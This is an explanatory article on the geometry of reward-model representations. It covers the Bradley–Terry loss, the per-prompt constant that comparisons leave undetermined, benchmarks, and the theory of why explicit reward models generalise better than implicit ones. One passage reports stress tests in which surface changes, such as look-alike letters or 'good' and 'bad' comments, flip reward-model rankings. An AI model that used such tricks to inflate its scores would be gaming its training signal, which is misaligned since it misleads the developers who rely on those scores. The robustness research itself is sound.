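# The geometry of reward-model representations

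## How a reward model turns text into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the networks behind chatbots, which write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. To score a text, the reward model first converts it into a list of a few thousand numbers, called the text's hidden representation. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions, and the model computes the reward from that point alone. The geometry of reward-model representations is the arrangement of these points, including which texts lie close together, which directions separate good answers from bad ones, and whether those directions are the same for a cooking question as for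 a programming task. This arrangement matters in practice because developers apply reward models mostly to texts that no person has judged.

### From a language model to a scorer

OpenAI described the now standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it a little further) on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its responses earned higher reward. Developers also use reward models outside training, to pick the best of several sampled responses or to filter a dataset.

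The rankings are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When OpenAI trained reward models on rankings from four fifths of the labellers, the models predicted the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

A reward model starts out as a language model. At each token, a language model computes a hidden representation of the text so far. A final layer, the unembedding matrix, turns that representation into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the next-token probabilities. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a single vector of weights called the scalar head.

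The reward is the head's output at the last token. The network computes each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so only the last hidden state can reflect the whole response. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual code, which finds the last non-padding token of each text and passes its final-layer hidden state through one linear layer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows the head's output along one summary. The output is −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker, and only this last value is used as the reward.

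Write x for the prompt, y for the response, h(x, y) for the hidden representation at the scored token and w for the scalar head. The reward is then an inner product, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set it out:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The model computes the score by multiplying each entry of w by the matching entry of h and adding the results. Some implementations also add the same constant to every score, which doesn't affect comparisons between scores. Razin and colleagues call a model of this form an explicit reward model, in contrast to an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more probable it is under a trained language model than under a reference model.

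### Learning from comparisons

Labellers supply choices, and the network has to supply numbers. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate it with the prompt "Please suggest a drink" and two responses, one for coffee and one for tea. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the first response is

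P(first preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards enters. A gap of 0 means an even split. If 51% of people prefer coffee, the gap is about 0.04, and if 88% do, it is about 2.

Training runs this formula backwards. For each comparison, call the response that the labeller preferred the chosen response and the other one the rejected response. Their difference in reward is the margin. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is

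loss = −ln σ(margin)

and training changes the weights of the network and the head together so as to lower the average loss over all comparisons. A margin of 2 costs 0.13, a margin of 0 costs 0.69 and a margin of −2, where the model has the pair the wrong way round, costs 2.13. The loss never reaches zero, but it flattens out as the margin grows.

In the classical Bradley–Terry model, each item has its own score, like a chess player's rating, and an item that has never been compared with another has none. A reward model instead computes every score with a single function of the text. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that a shared function can make predictions for prompts and responses outside the training data. The quality of those predictions depends on where the network's representations of the new texts lie relative to those of the training texts.

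### The geometry of one score

An inner product also has a geometric form:

r = |w| |h| cos θ

Here |w| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The head w is the same for all texts, so the reward measures how far h extends in the direction of w. A text can score high because its representation points along w or is long.

All points with the same reward lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface perpendicular to w. Moving a point within its hyperplane doesn't change its score. In a model with 4,096-dimensional representations, the score depends only on a point's position along w, so moving the point in any of the 4,095 directions at right angles to w has no effect.

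In a two-dimensional example with w = (1, 0), the reward is the first coordinate of a response's representation. Response A, at (3, 1), has a reward of 3, and response B, at (1, 4), has a reward of 1. The margin is 2, so the model predicts that a person prefers A with probability σ(2), about 0.88. A third response, C, at (3, 9), also has a reward of 3 and ties with A, although it lies 8 units from A, more than twice as far as B does. C is also much closer in angle to B than to A. B and C are both more than 70 degrees from w, while A is 18 degrees from it. C still ties with A because its vector is three times as long.

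The difference vector, the chosen representation minus the rejected one, carries the same information for a pair. Its length is the representation distance, and its inner product with w is the margin. For A and B, the difference vector is (2, −3), with length 3.6 and margin 2. For A and C, the length is 8 and the margin is 0. The distance between two representations therefore limits how much their rewards can differ, but the actual difference also depends on the direction of the difference vector.

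A difference at right angles to w is certain to leave the score unchanged only at the final layer, and only for the current w. At an earlier layer, such a difference may still affect the score, because later layers can turn it into a difference along w. Further training can also change w, so that a direction that had no effect on the score begins to affect it. Suppose a little more training tilts w to (1, 0.1). For A and B, the pair in the training data, the predicted preference for A falls only from 0.88 to 0.85. But A now scores 3.1 and C scores 3.9, so the model, which had scored them equally, now predicts a 69% preference for C.

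### The constant that comparisons leave open

Take all the responses to one prompt and add the same number c(x) to each of their rewards. For any chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ to that prompt,

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Adding the same number to the rewards of two responses to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Rewards of 103 and 101 fit the labeller's choice exactly as well as 3 and 1. The classical Bradley–Terry model has one such free constant for its whole set of items, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes it by requiring the scores to sum to zero. A reward model has one for every prompt, because labellers compare responses only within a prompt. Like results from football leagues whose teams never meet, these comparisons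 rank the responses to each prompt but do not determine how responses to different prompts compare, however many comparisons are collected.

Shifting all the responses to a prompt by the same vector, whether along w or perpendicular to it, does not change the loss. For a fixed head, the comparisons constrain only how far each difference vector between final representations extends along w. Something other than the comparisons must therefore determine where one prompt's cluster of responses lies relative to another's, which is much of what "arrangement" means here.

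One constraint on a prompt's reward level comes from the network itself, which uses the same weights for every prompt and so cannot assign each one an arbitrary constant. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) tested how regular the resulting levels are. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and averaged the rewards for each prompt. They then predicted the average from the prompt alone, using a linear formula on top of a general-purpose text embedding. For one reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the formula explained between 46% and 59% of the variance on held-out prompts. The loss does not require this regularity. The paper speculates that training on many prompts with few responses each may push the network towards a single scale. The averages reflect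 both the free constant and real differences in how well the language models handle each prompt, so the result shows that the levels are regular but not that they are correct.

The initial weights are a second source. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. These disagreements are about responses to the same prompt, so they do not measure the constant directly. They do show that the initial weights determine things the preference data leave open, and the constant is the clearest example.

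Developers can also fix the constant by convention. Eisenstein and colleagues needed comparable scores in order to combine several reward models, so they added a small penalty proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two rewards in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. In the example, rewards of 3 and 1 incur a penalty proportional to 16, while rewards of 1 and −1 incur none and give the same preference probability of 0.88. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty to train a reward model for mathematics. The drawback is that a pair's rewards are centred on zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. For InstructGPT, OpenAI made a cruder adjustment, adding a single bias to all scores so that the contractors' sample answers averaged zero. This leaves the differences in level between prompts unchanged. Training on absolute ratings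 removes the freedom to choose a constant, because each response is rated on its own rather than against another.

This matters when scores are compared across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a dataset or to reject everything below a threshold, but not when choosing the best of several responses to one prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts account for considerably more of the variation in released reward models' scores than in human ratings. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, these differences accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores of six released models and essentially none of the variation in the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer set, they accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation in the scores of 18 released models and 26% of the variation in the human ratings.

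Prompt levels evidently carry information about quality, even in models whose training loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the levels by subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the top 30% of the HelpSteer pool got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six were trained only on pairwise preferences, and they lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points. Some of the lost information may be real variation in how well models answer a given prompt, which the subtraction removes along with the arbitrary part of the levels.

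The same paper also compares small reward models whose training differed only in whether the loss tied each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with this anchor selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the model without it did, even though it was slightly worse at ranking responses within a prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

### What RewardBench measures

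The most often quoted benchmarks test only the first skill. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four sections: chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. A reward model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score, and guessing yields 50%. The best model in the original paper scored 89.0 overall, a figure that also includes older preference test sets at half weight.

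*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties). In every domain except ties, the model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model's credit on these depends on whether it scores all right answers above all wrong ones, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The leading model in the paper averaged 84.1, but scored only 66.3 on precise instruction following.

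Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change any result on either benchmark, including the ties. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good results from training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer benchmark track performance in best-of-several selection well, but that a policy trained with a high-scoring reward model can still do badly if the two were built from different base models.

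### Tools for measuring an arrangement

Accuracy summarises what the head returns. To describe the representations behind it, researchers use a handful of standard measurements.

The angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, regardless of their lengths. Papers usually report its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In high dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. Their cosine in 4,096 dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 between two difference vectors is far larger than expected by chance.

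The centroid of a group of texts is the average of their hidden representations. Straight-line distance from the centroid ignores the group's shape, while Mahalanobis distance accounts for it by measuring in units of the group's spread in each direction. For a representation h and a group with centroid μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ). Suppose a group is centred on (3, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. The point (3, 9) is 8 units from the centroid in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2. The point (6, 1) is 3 units away and has a Mahalanobis distance of 3, so it is more unusual for this group.

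Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In the group just described, the first component is vertical and accounts for 94% of the variance, but the head w = (1, 0) gives this component zero weight. Reward can therefore depend entirely on a component that accounts for little of the variance.

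A linear probe is a linear formula that researchers fit to a frozen network's representations to predict some property of the text, such as its length or topic. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' predictor is a linear probe fitted to embeddings of the prompt. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the head uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates each hidden representation h as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary of directions. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength aᵢ in a given text, it contributes aᵢ (w · dᵢ) to the reward. People can try to name each contribution by reading the texts where its feature is active. This breakdown of the score is approximate, because the part of h that the dictionary fails to reproduce can also contribute to the reward.

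## What theory predicts about generalisation from hidden representations

A reward model applies the same head to every text, so training it on a comparison about cooking also changes the scores of answers about programming. To simplify their analysis, Razin and colleagues assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and training updates only the scalar head. Under that assumption, a short, exact formula gives the effect of a training step on the score of any other text.

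### One training step

Write d for the difference vector of a training comparison, so that its margin is w · d. Training moves w in the direction that lowers the Bradley–Terry loss fastest. That direction is d itself, because no other change to w of the same size raises the margin as much. How far w moves depends on the model's current error,

g = 1 − σ(w · d)

which is the probability that the model gives to the choice the labeller did not make. An undecided model has an error of 0.5, and a model with a margin of 2 has an error of 0.12. If η is the learning rate, a small number that developers choose to control the size of each step, the new head is

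w_new = w + η g d

The reward of another text, with representation h, therefore changes by

w_new · h − w · h = η g (h · d)

Suppose the difference vector is (2, −1), the learning rate is 0.1 and the error is 0.5. A text with representation (1, 1) has an inner product of 1 with the difference vector, so its reward rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. A text with representation (0, 3) has an inner product of −3, so its reward falls by 0.15. These changes occur even if the texts are unrelated to the training prompt. A text's wording affects the change only through its representation h, so two texts with the same representation gain or lose the same amount even if they share no words.

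The training pair's own margin rises by η g |d|², which is 0.25 here, so the margin rises more when the pair's representations are farther apart.

### From one prompt to another

If two responses to a new prompt have the difference vector d′, the training step changes their margin by

η g (d′ · d)

Suppose the texts at (1, 1) and (0, 3) are two responses to one new prompt. Their difference vector is (1, −2), and its inner product with (2, −1) is 4, so the margin of the first response over the second rises by 0.20. This is the 0.05 the first response gained plus the 0.15 the second lost.

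A preference therefore transfers between prompts when the difference vectors point in similar directions. If they are perpendicular, training on one prompt does not change the ranking on the other, and if they point in opposing directions, it pushes that ranking the wrong way. The last case could arise if a labeller prefers the shorter of two answers to a question about a train time but the longer of two answers to a request for a detailed tutorial. If the network represents length along one direction, training on each comparison partly undoes the effect of the other.

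Adding the same vector to both responses' representations alters how much the training step changes each reward, but not how much it changes the margin. In the example, adding (0, 10) moves the responses to (1, 11) and (0, 13). The same step now lowers their rewards by 0.45 and 0.65, and the margin still rises by 0.20. Training on other prompts can therefore cause the rewards of all responses to a prompt to drift together, and no comparison within that prompt corrects the drift.

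After a whole training run, the final head equals the initial head plus a weighted sum of the training difference vectors, where each pair's weight is the total of η g over the steps that used it. The margin of a new pair is its initial margin plus the same weighted sum of the inner products between its difference vector and the training difference vectors. Many weak alignments can therefore add up to a large change in margin if they have the same sign. Suppose 1,000 training pairs all have difference vectors of length 1 and equal weight, in 4,096 dimensions. If each has a cosine of 0.05 with the new pair's difference vector, also of length 1, the inner products sum to 50. If the training vectors point in random directions, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.5 in size.

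### The maximum-margin theorem

The one-step formula gives the direction of change but not the result of training. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem about that result in a much simplified case. The representations are fixed, every training response is a single token, and the training data are separable, meaning that some head ranks every training pair correctly. The theorem's comparison with implicit reward models requires them to meet the same conditions. The learning rate must also be small enough for training to be stable. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

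With enough training, an explicit reward model then ranks correctly at least those test pairs that one particular vector u ranks correctly. That vector is the solution to

minimise |u|² subject to u · dᵢ ≥ 1 for every training pair i

Many directions may rank all the training pairs correctly. Among these, the maximum-margin direction is the one that makes the smallest score gap within any pair as large as possible.

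If two training pairs have the difference vectors (2, −1) and (1, 1), the maximum-margin direction is (2, 1), and both vectors extend 1.34 units along it. The sum of the vectors, (3, 0), also ranks both pairs correctly, but the vectors extend 2 units and 1 unit along it, so it separates the second pair less clearly. The two directions can rank new pairs differently. If the better response to a new prompt differs from the worse one by (−1, 3), only the maximum-margin direction ranks the pair correctly, and if the difference is (1, −3), only the direction of the sum does.

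Gradient descent ends up at the maximum-margin direction because of the error term g. Once the head ranks every training pair correctly, it can lower the loss further by growing longer, which increases all the margins but shrinks the errors at very different speeds. A pair with a margin of 6 has an error about 48 times smaller than a pair with a margin of 2, so the pairs with the smallest margins eventually supply nearly all of each update. This step of the proof comes from a 2018 result by Daniel Soudry and colleagues on logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a linear formula. The result applies here because, with fixed representations, fitting a scalar head with the Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on the difference vectors.

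The guarantee that the reward model generalises holds only if the maximum-margin direction for the training pairs also separates good from bad responses to new prompts, which depends on the representations.

Separability is also weak evidence of good structure when there are fewer training pairs than dimensions. In that case, if no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, any set of labels, even a random one, has some head that fits it perfectly. With 2,000 comparisons and 4,096 dimensions, a perfect fit on the training set therefore shows little about whether the head has found a direction that generalises. With tens of thousands of comparisons and labellers who disagree as often as InstructGPT's did, a perfect fit with fixed representations is unlikely, and without one the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also describes the limit of endless training, whereas developers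 usually make only a few passes over the data.

### Why implicit reward models behave differently

Razin and colleagues developed this theory to explain a puzzle. Implicit reward models tend to be less accurate on new data than explicit ones, although developers can build both from the same language model with the same comparisons and the same loss. An implicit reward model computes

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

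where π is the trained language model, π_ref is the reference model, usually the same model before training, and β is a fixed positive number. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that every language model defines a reward in this way. They used the result to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Implicit reward models remain in use partly because they can score parts of a response. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that a model trained on labels for whole solutions can still reward each step, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. The paper also notes a possible mismatch, since training fits only the total.

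To analyse an implicit reward model, Razin and colleagues again hold the hidden representations fixed and update only the last layer, which here is the unembedding matrix. The effect of a training step on a new response now involves every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the training responses. Each pairing contributes the inner product of the hidden representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Contributions from the chosen response count positively and those from the rejected response negatively. The coefficient is

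(1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − p₁ − p₂ + s

Here p₁ is the probability of the new token in the training context, p₂ is the probability of the training token in the new context, and s measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. (It is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the product of the two probabilities.)

Suppose a training prompt and a new prompt are so alike that the language model predicts "yes" with probability 0.5, "sure" with 0.4 and "certainly" with 0.1 for both. The overlap s is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen training response is "yes", the coefficient for the new response "yes" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, so its reward rises. For "sure" the coefficient is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, and for "certainly" it is −0.18. The training step therefore lowers the reward of both, although they mean the same as "yes". This happens because next-token probabilities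 must sum to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of its alternatives, especially the likely ones. An explicit reward model doesn't have this constraint, so if the network represents the three answers in nearly the same way, their rewards rise together.

In the simplified setting of the theorem, an implicit reward model learns nothing about unseen answers. Each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, and training never changes the row of a token that doesn't appear as a response. The reward gap between two unseen tokens therefore stays at its starting value of zero, and the model's accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50%, with ties counting as half correct. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that responses are single tokens and that hidden representations are fixed. Longer responses share many tokens with the training data, and a network that can change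 its representations can also change the probabilities of unseen tokens.

### Rival explanations

Other researchers had suggested a simpler reason for the weakness of implicit reward models. Raising the reward that such a model gives a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write that answer, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one. An implicit reward model would then have the harder task.

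Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones while remaining very unlikely to write a correct answer itself. Ranking depends only on how the probability of each answer changes relative to the reference model, and a small relative change is enough. The model can give every correct answer a reward β higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. If the reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model can recognise correct answers and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of writing one.

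They also tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally hard to find. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points each. On 200 new networks, the implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time and the explicit models 98.0%. The implicit models produced no valid routes when asked to write them, even for the networks in the training set.

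Two further differences between the reward types could matter. An implicit reward draws on the hidden representations at every token rather than only the last, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The researchers built an explicit reward model that scores the average of all hidden representations in the response, and an implicit one without a reference model. Both variants, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the originals.

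### Paraphrased answers to simple questions

The most direct test of the theory used prompts from Persona, a dataset of questions about whether a language model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Starting from four small language models, they trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts. They then replaced the responses with new ones, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

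Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly on the training prompts and 40 new ones. On the new wordings, the explicit models again had an accuracy of 1.0, but the implicit models scored only 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new prompts, so they preferred disagreement almost every time.

An accuracy near zero is much worse than guessing, and the theorem alone would predict 0.5. The coefficients in the update formula can produce a reversal, since training on "yes" pushes down its synonyms. The choice of wordings may have made the reversal more extreme. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response", and half of the rejected training responses begin with "My judgement", so training may have lowered the reward of any answer that opens with "My". The model would still be relying on tokens, as the theory predicts, but another set of paraphrases might give an accuracy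 closer to 0.5.

The explicit models' perfect score is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the task only requires distinguishing agreement from disagreement, and a pretrained language model surely represents the two differently.

### Paraphrase, translation and new domains

A larger experiment used six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from each one on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses. They tested the reward models on 200 held-out comparisons, on versions of these that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on comparisons about mathematics and code. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 training comparisons from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracies.

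| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased and translated UltraFeedback | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

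After training on chat, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit models when the wording changed but the content did not. On the paraphrases, the explicit models scored 0.687 and the implicit models 0.579, and every explicit model beat the implicit model built from the same language model. The lead was smaller on translations, at 0.645 against 0.616 in French and 0.662 against 0.612 in Spanish. All the models had over 99% accuracy on their training comparisons, so a poorer fit to the training set doesn't explain the gap.

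The explicit models lost their advantage when the domain changed. The chat-trained implicit models did much better than the explicit models on RewardBench's mathematics pairs (0.737 against 0.513) and code pairs (0.830 against 0.754), and matched them on RewardMATH. The theory gives no reason to expect explicit models to win here, because mathematics pairs may differ along different directions from chat pairs. But it doesn't explain why the implicit models should be better, and Razin and colleagues leave that open.

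The mathematics results call for some caution because a model can get the test pairs right or wrong by format alone. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, point out that every chosen solution in RewardBench's mathematics pairs puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. On these pairs, the implicit models scored 0.737 after chat training and 0.515 after mathematics training, while the explicit models scored 0.513 and 0.988. Some of these differences may reflect a preference for one format over the other. The paraphrase and translation results don't have this problem.

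Both explicit and implicit models trained on mathematics were close to guessing on chat, with accuracies of 0.487 and 0.475 respectively on the original UltraFeedback responses. The theory predicts that the inner products between the difference vectors of mathematics pairs and those of chat pairs are near zero on average, or cancel. The experiment did not measure these inner products, so this remains a prediction.

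Razin and colleagues also tried a generative reward model, which takes the prompt and response followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It has no scalar head but, like the explicit models, it scores a text from a hidden representation computed after the whole response. After chat training, its accuracy on paraphrases and translations was 0.666, about the same as the explicit models' accuracy. This suggests that reading the score from a representation of the whole text matters more than the form of the head.

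Results on released models show the same pattern, though the comparison is less controlled. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of generalisation across diverse preferences, an explicit reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Reward-V2) averages 68.0, while an implicit one from the same family (Tulu-3-8B-DPO) averages 55.4. Different teams trained these two models on different data, which could account for much of the gap.

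### The assumption of fixed representations

In practice, developers usually train the whole network along with the head, so the representations change. Razin and colleagues give several reasons for assuming that the representations stay fixed. Some reward models perform competitively even though their developers trained only the layers on top of a frozen network. If the network does change, the formula for one training step keeps its form but gains extra terms, because every layer's update contributes to the change in reward. These terms depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues also trained all the parameters in their experiments with Persona, UltraFeedback and RewardMATH, and the results on changed wording still matched the theory's predictions.

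The last argument is the strongest, and a further check supports it. Before training any reward model on the Persona data, the researchers computed the maximum-margin direction from the original language models' representations of the training responses. This direction correctly ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others. So the geometry that made the explicit models generalise was already present in the language models.

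It is less clear how far this extends. The head has a few thousand weights and the network below it has billions, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the extra terms stay small. The UltraFeedback runs were also short, with about 310 updates at a low learning rate, so the representations had little opportunity to change. A longer run on more data, such as InstructGPT's, could change them considerably. The paper reports the check on the initial geometry for Persona, where agreement and disagreement were probably easy to separate from the start. The same measurement on UltraFeedback would be more informative.

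### Explicit reward models that fail on paraphrases

An explicit reward model's score depends on the wording only through h, but the network computes h from the wording, so whether a paraphrase keeps the original's score has to be tested. In released models, it often doesn't. Wu and colleagues altered the prompts and responses in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested seven leading reward models with scalar heads and three generative ones that compare two responses directly. The table shows some results for one scalar-head model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

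| Change to the text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks around prompt and responses | 91% | 92% |
| Add typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase prompt and responses | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Swap the answer formats of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
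| Add "bad" to the correct program and "good" to the incorrect one | 93% | 22% |

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of InternLM2-20B-Reward, another scalar-head model, from 88% to 80%. Of the seven models, the one that was most accurate on the unaltered data was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

If a change moves the chosen response's representation by e⁺ and the rejected one's by e⁻, the new margin is the old margin plus w · (e⁺ − e⁻). A change that moves both responses equally along w therefore doesn't change their ranking, however much it changes their scores. This fits the results for comments, where adding the word "bad" to both programs did no harm but adding it only to the correct one reversed most rankings. However, the experiments measured scores, not representations, and any scorer that deducts points for the word "bad" would show the same pattern. The pattern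 also doesn't hold for every model. Adding "bad" to both programs lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 from 80% to 60%.

Some of these failures count more against the theory than others. Adding the comment "bad" to every line of a program doesn't change how it runs, but a human reviewer might also mark it down. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues say they can't strictly guarantee the same meaning, though their spot checks looked reasonable. Some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that made a good answer worse. Still, a fall of 16 points is large, and look-alike letters change the tokens, and evidently the representations, without changing anything a human reader could see.

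Wu and colleagues tested no implicit models, so their benchmark doesn't contradict the claim that explicit reward models are more robust than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their own explicit models also lost accuracy, from 0.752 on the original UltraFeedback responses to 0.687 on the paraphrases. The benchmark does undermine the more optimistic reading of the theory, in which a network represents texts by their meaning and an explicit reward model automatically inherits this. The representations carry wording as well as meaning, and the head gives weight to both.

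Wu and colleagues found that training can reduce this weight. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's ratings and added a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the scores of each response and its paraphrase. The penalty pushes the displacement between the two representations towards a right angle with w. On RewardBench's chat section, the average loss of accuracy across all the changes fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, and the loss from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4. The model also became more robust to changes that were not in its training data, which would make sense if different changes of surface form displace the representation in related directions. But on the harder chat section, the loss from paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), and in the reasoning section it rose slightly (4.9 to 5.5). Accuracy on the unaltered chat pairs also fell, from 93.6% to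 90.5%.

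## Training experiments on distances and norms

The theory above holds the representations fixed, but in ordinary training each comparison updates the network along with the head, so the representations change too. The update tends to be larger when the representations of the two responses are farther apart.

### Distance and the size of an update

For the head, this follows from the formula for one training step, which moves w by η g |d|, where η is the learning rate, g is the error and |d| is the representation distance. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that only the error reflects how badly the model ranks the pair.

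Suppose two pairs both have a margin of −0.5, so the model misranks both with an error of 0.62. The representations are 1 unit apart in the close pair and 10 units apart in the distant pair. A step on the distant pair moves the head ten times as far and changes the pair's margin a hundred times as much, because a step raises a pair's own margin by η g |d|², where η is the learning rate, g is the error and |d| is the distance between the representations. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises the close pair's margin from −0.5 to only −0.494, but raises the distant pair's to 0.12, so the model now ranks the distant pair correctly.

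For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound. The network's weights affect the margin by moving the two representations, so the update is small if a change in the weights would move both in nearly the same way. Let J⁺ and J⁻ be the matrices of derivatives of the chosen and rejected representations with respect to the network's weights. The researchers assume that |J⁺ − J⁻| ≤ L |d| for some constant L. The gradient for the whole model, head included, then has a size of at most

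g |d| √(1 + L²|w|²)

This assumption is strong because it implies that every change in the weights affects two texts identically if their final representations are identical. A correct program and a copy with one bug contain different tokens, so the earlier layers process them differently even if their final representations nearly coincide. Some change in the weights could therefore still move those representations further apart.

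Xie and colleagues tested whether distance matters for the whole network by computing the gradient of the margin with respect to all the weights and comparing its size with the representation distance. The correlation was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a small language model from Google. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training, which leaves more than half the variance unexplained, and 0.93 after some training. The researchers also sorted pairs into bins with nearly equal margins, which holds the error almost constant. Within each bin, the gradient of the loss grew systematically with distance.

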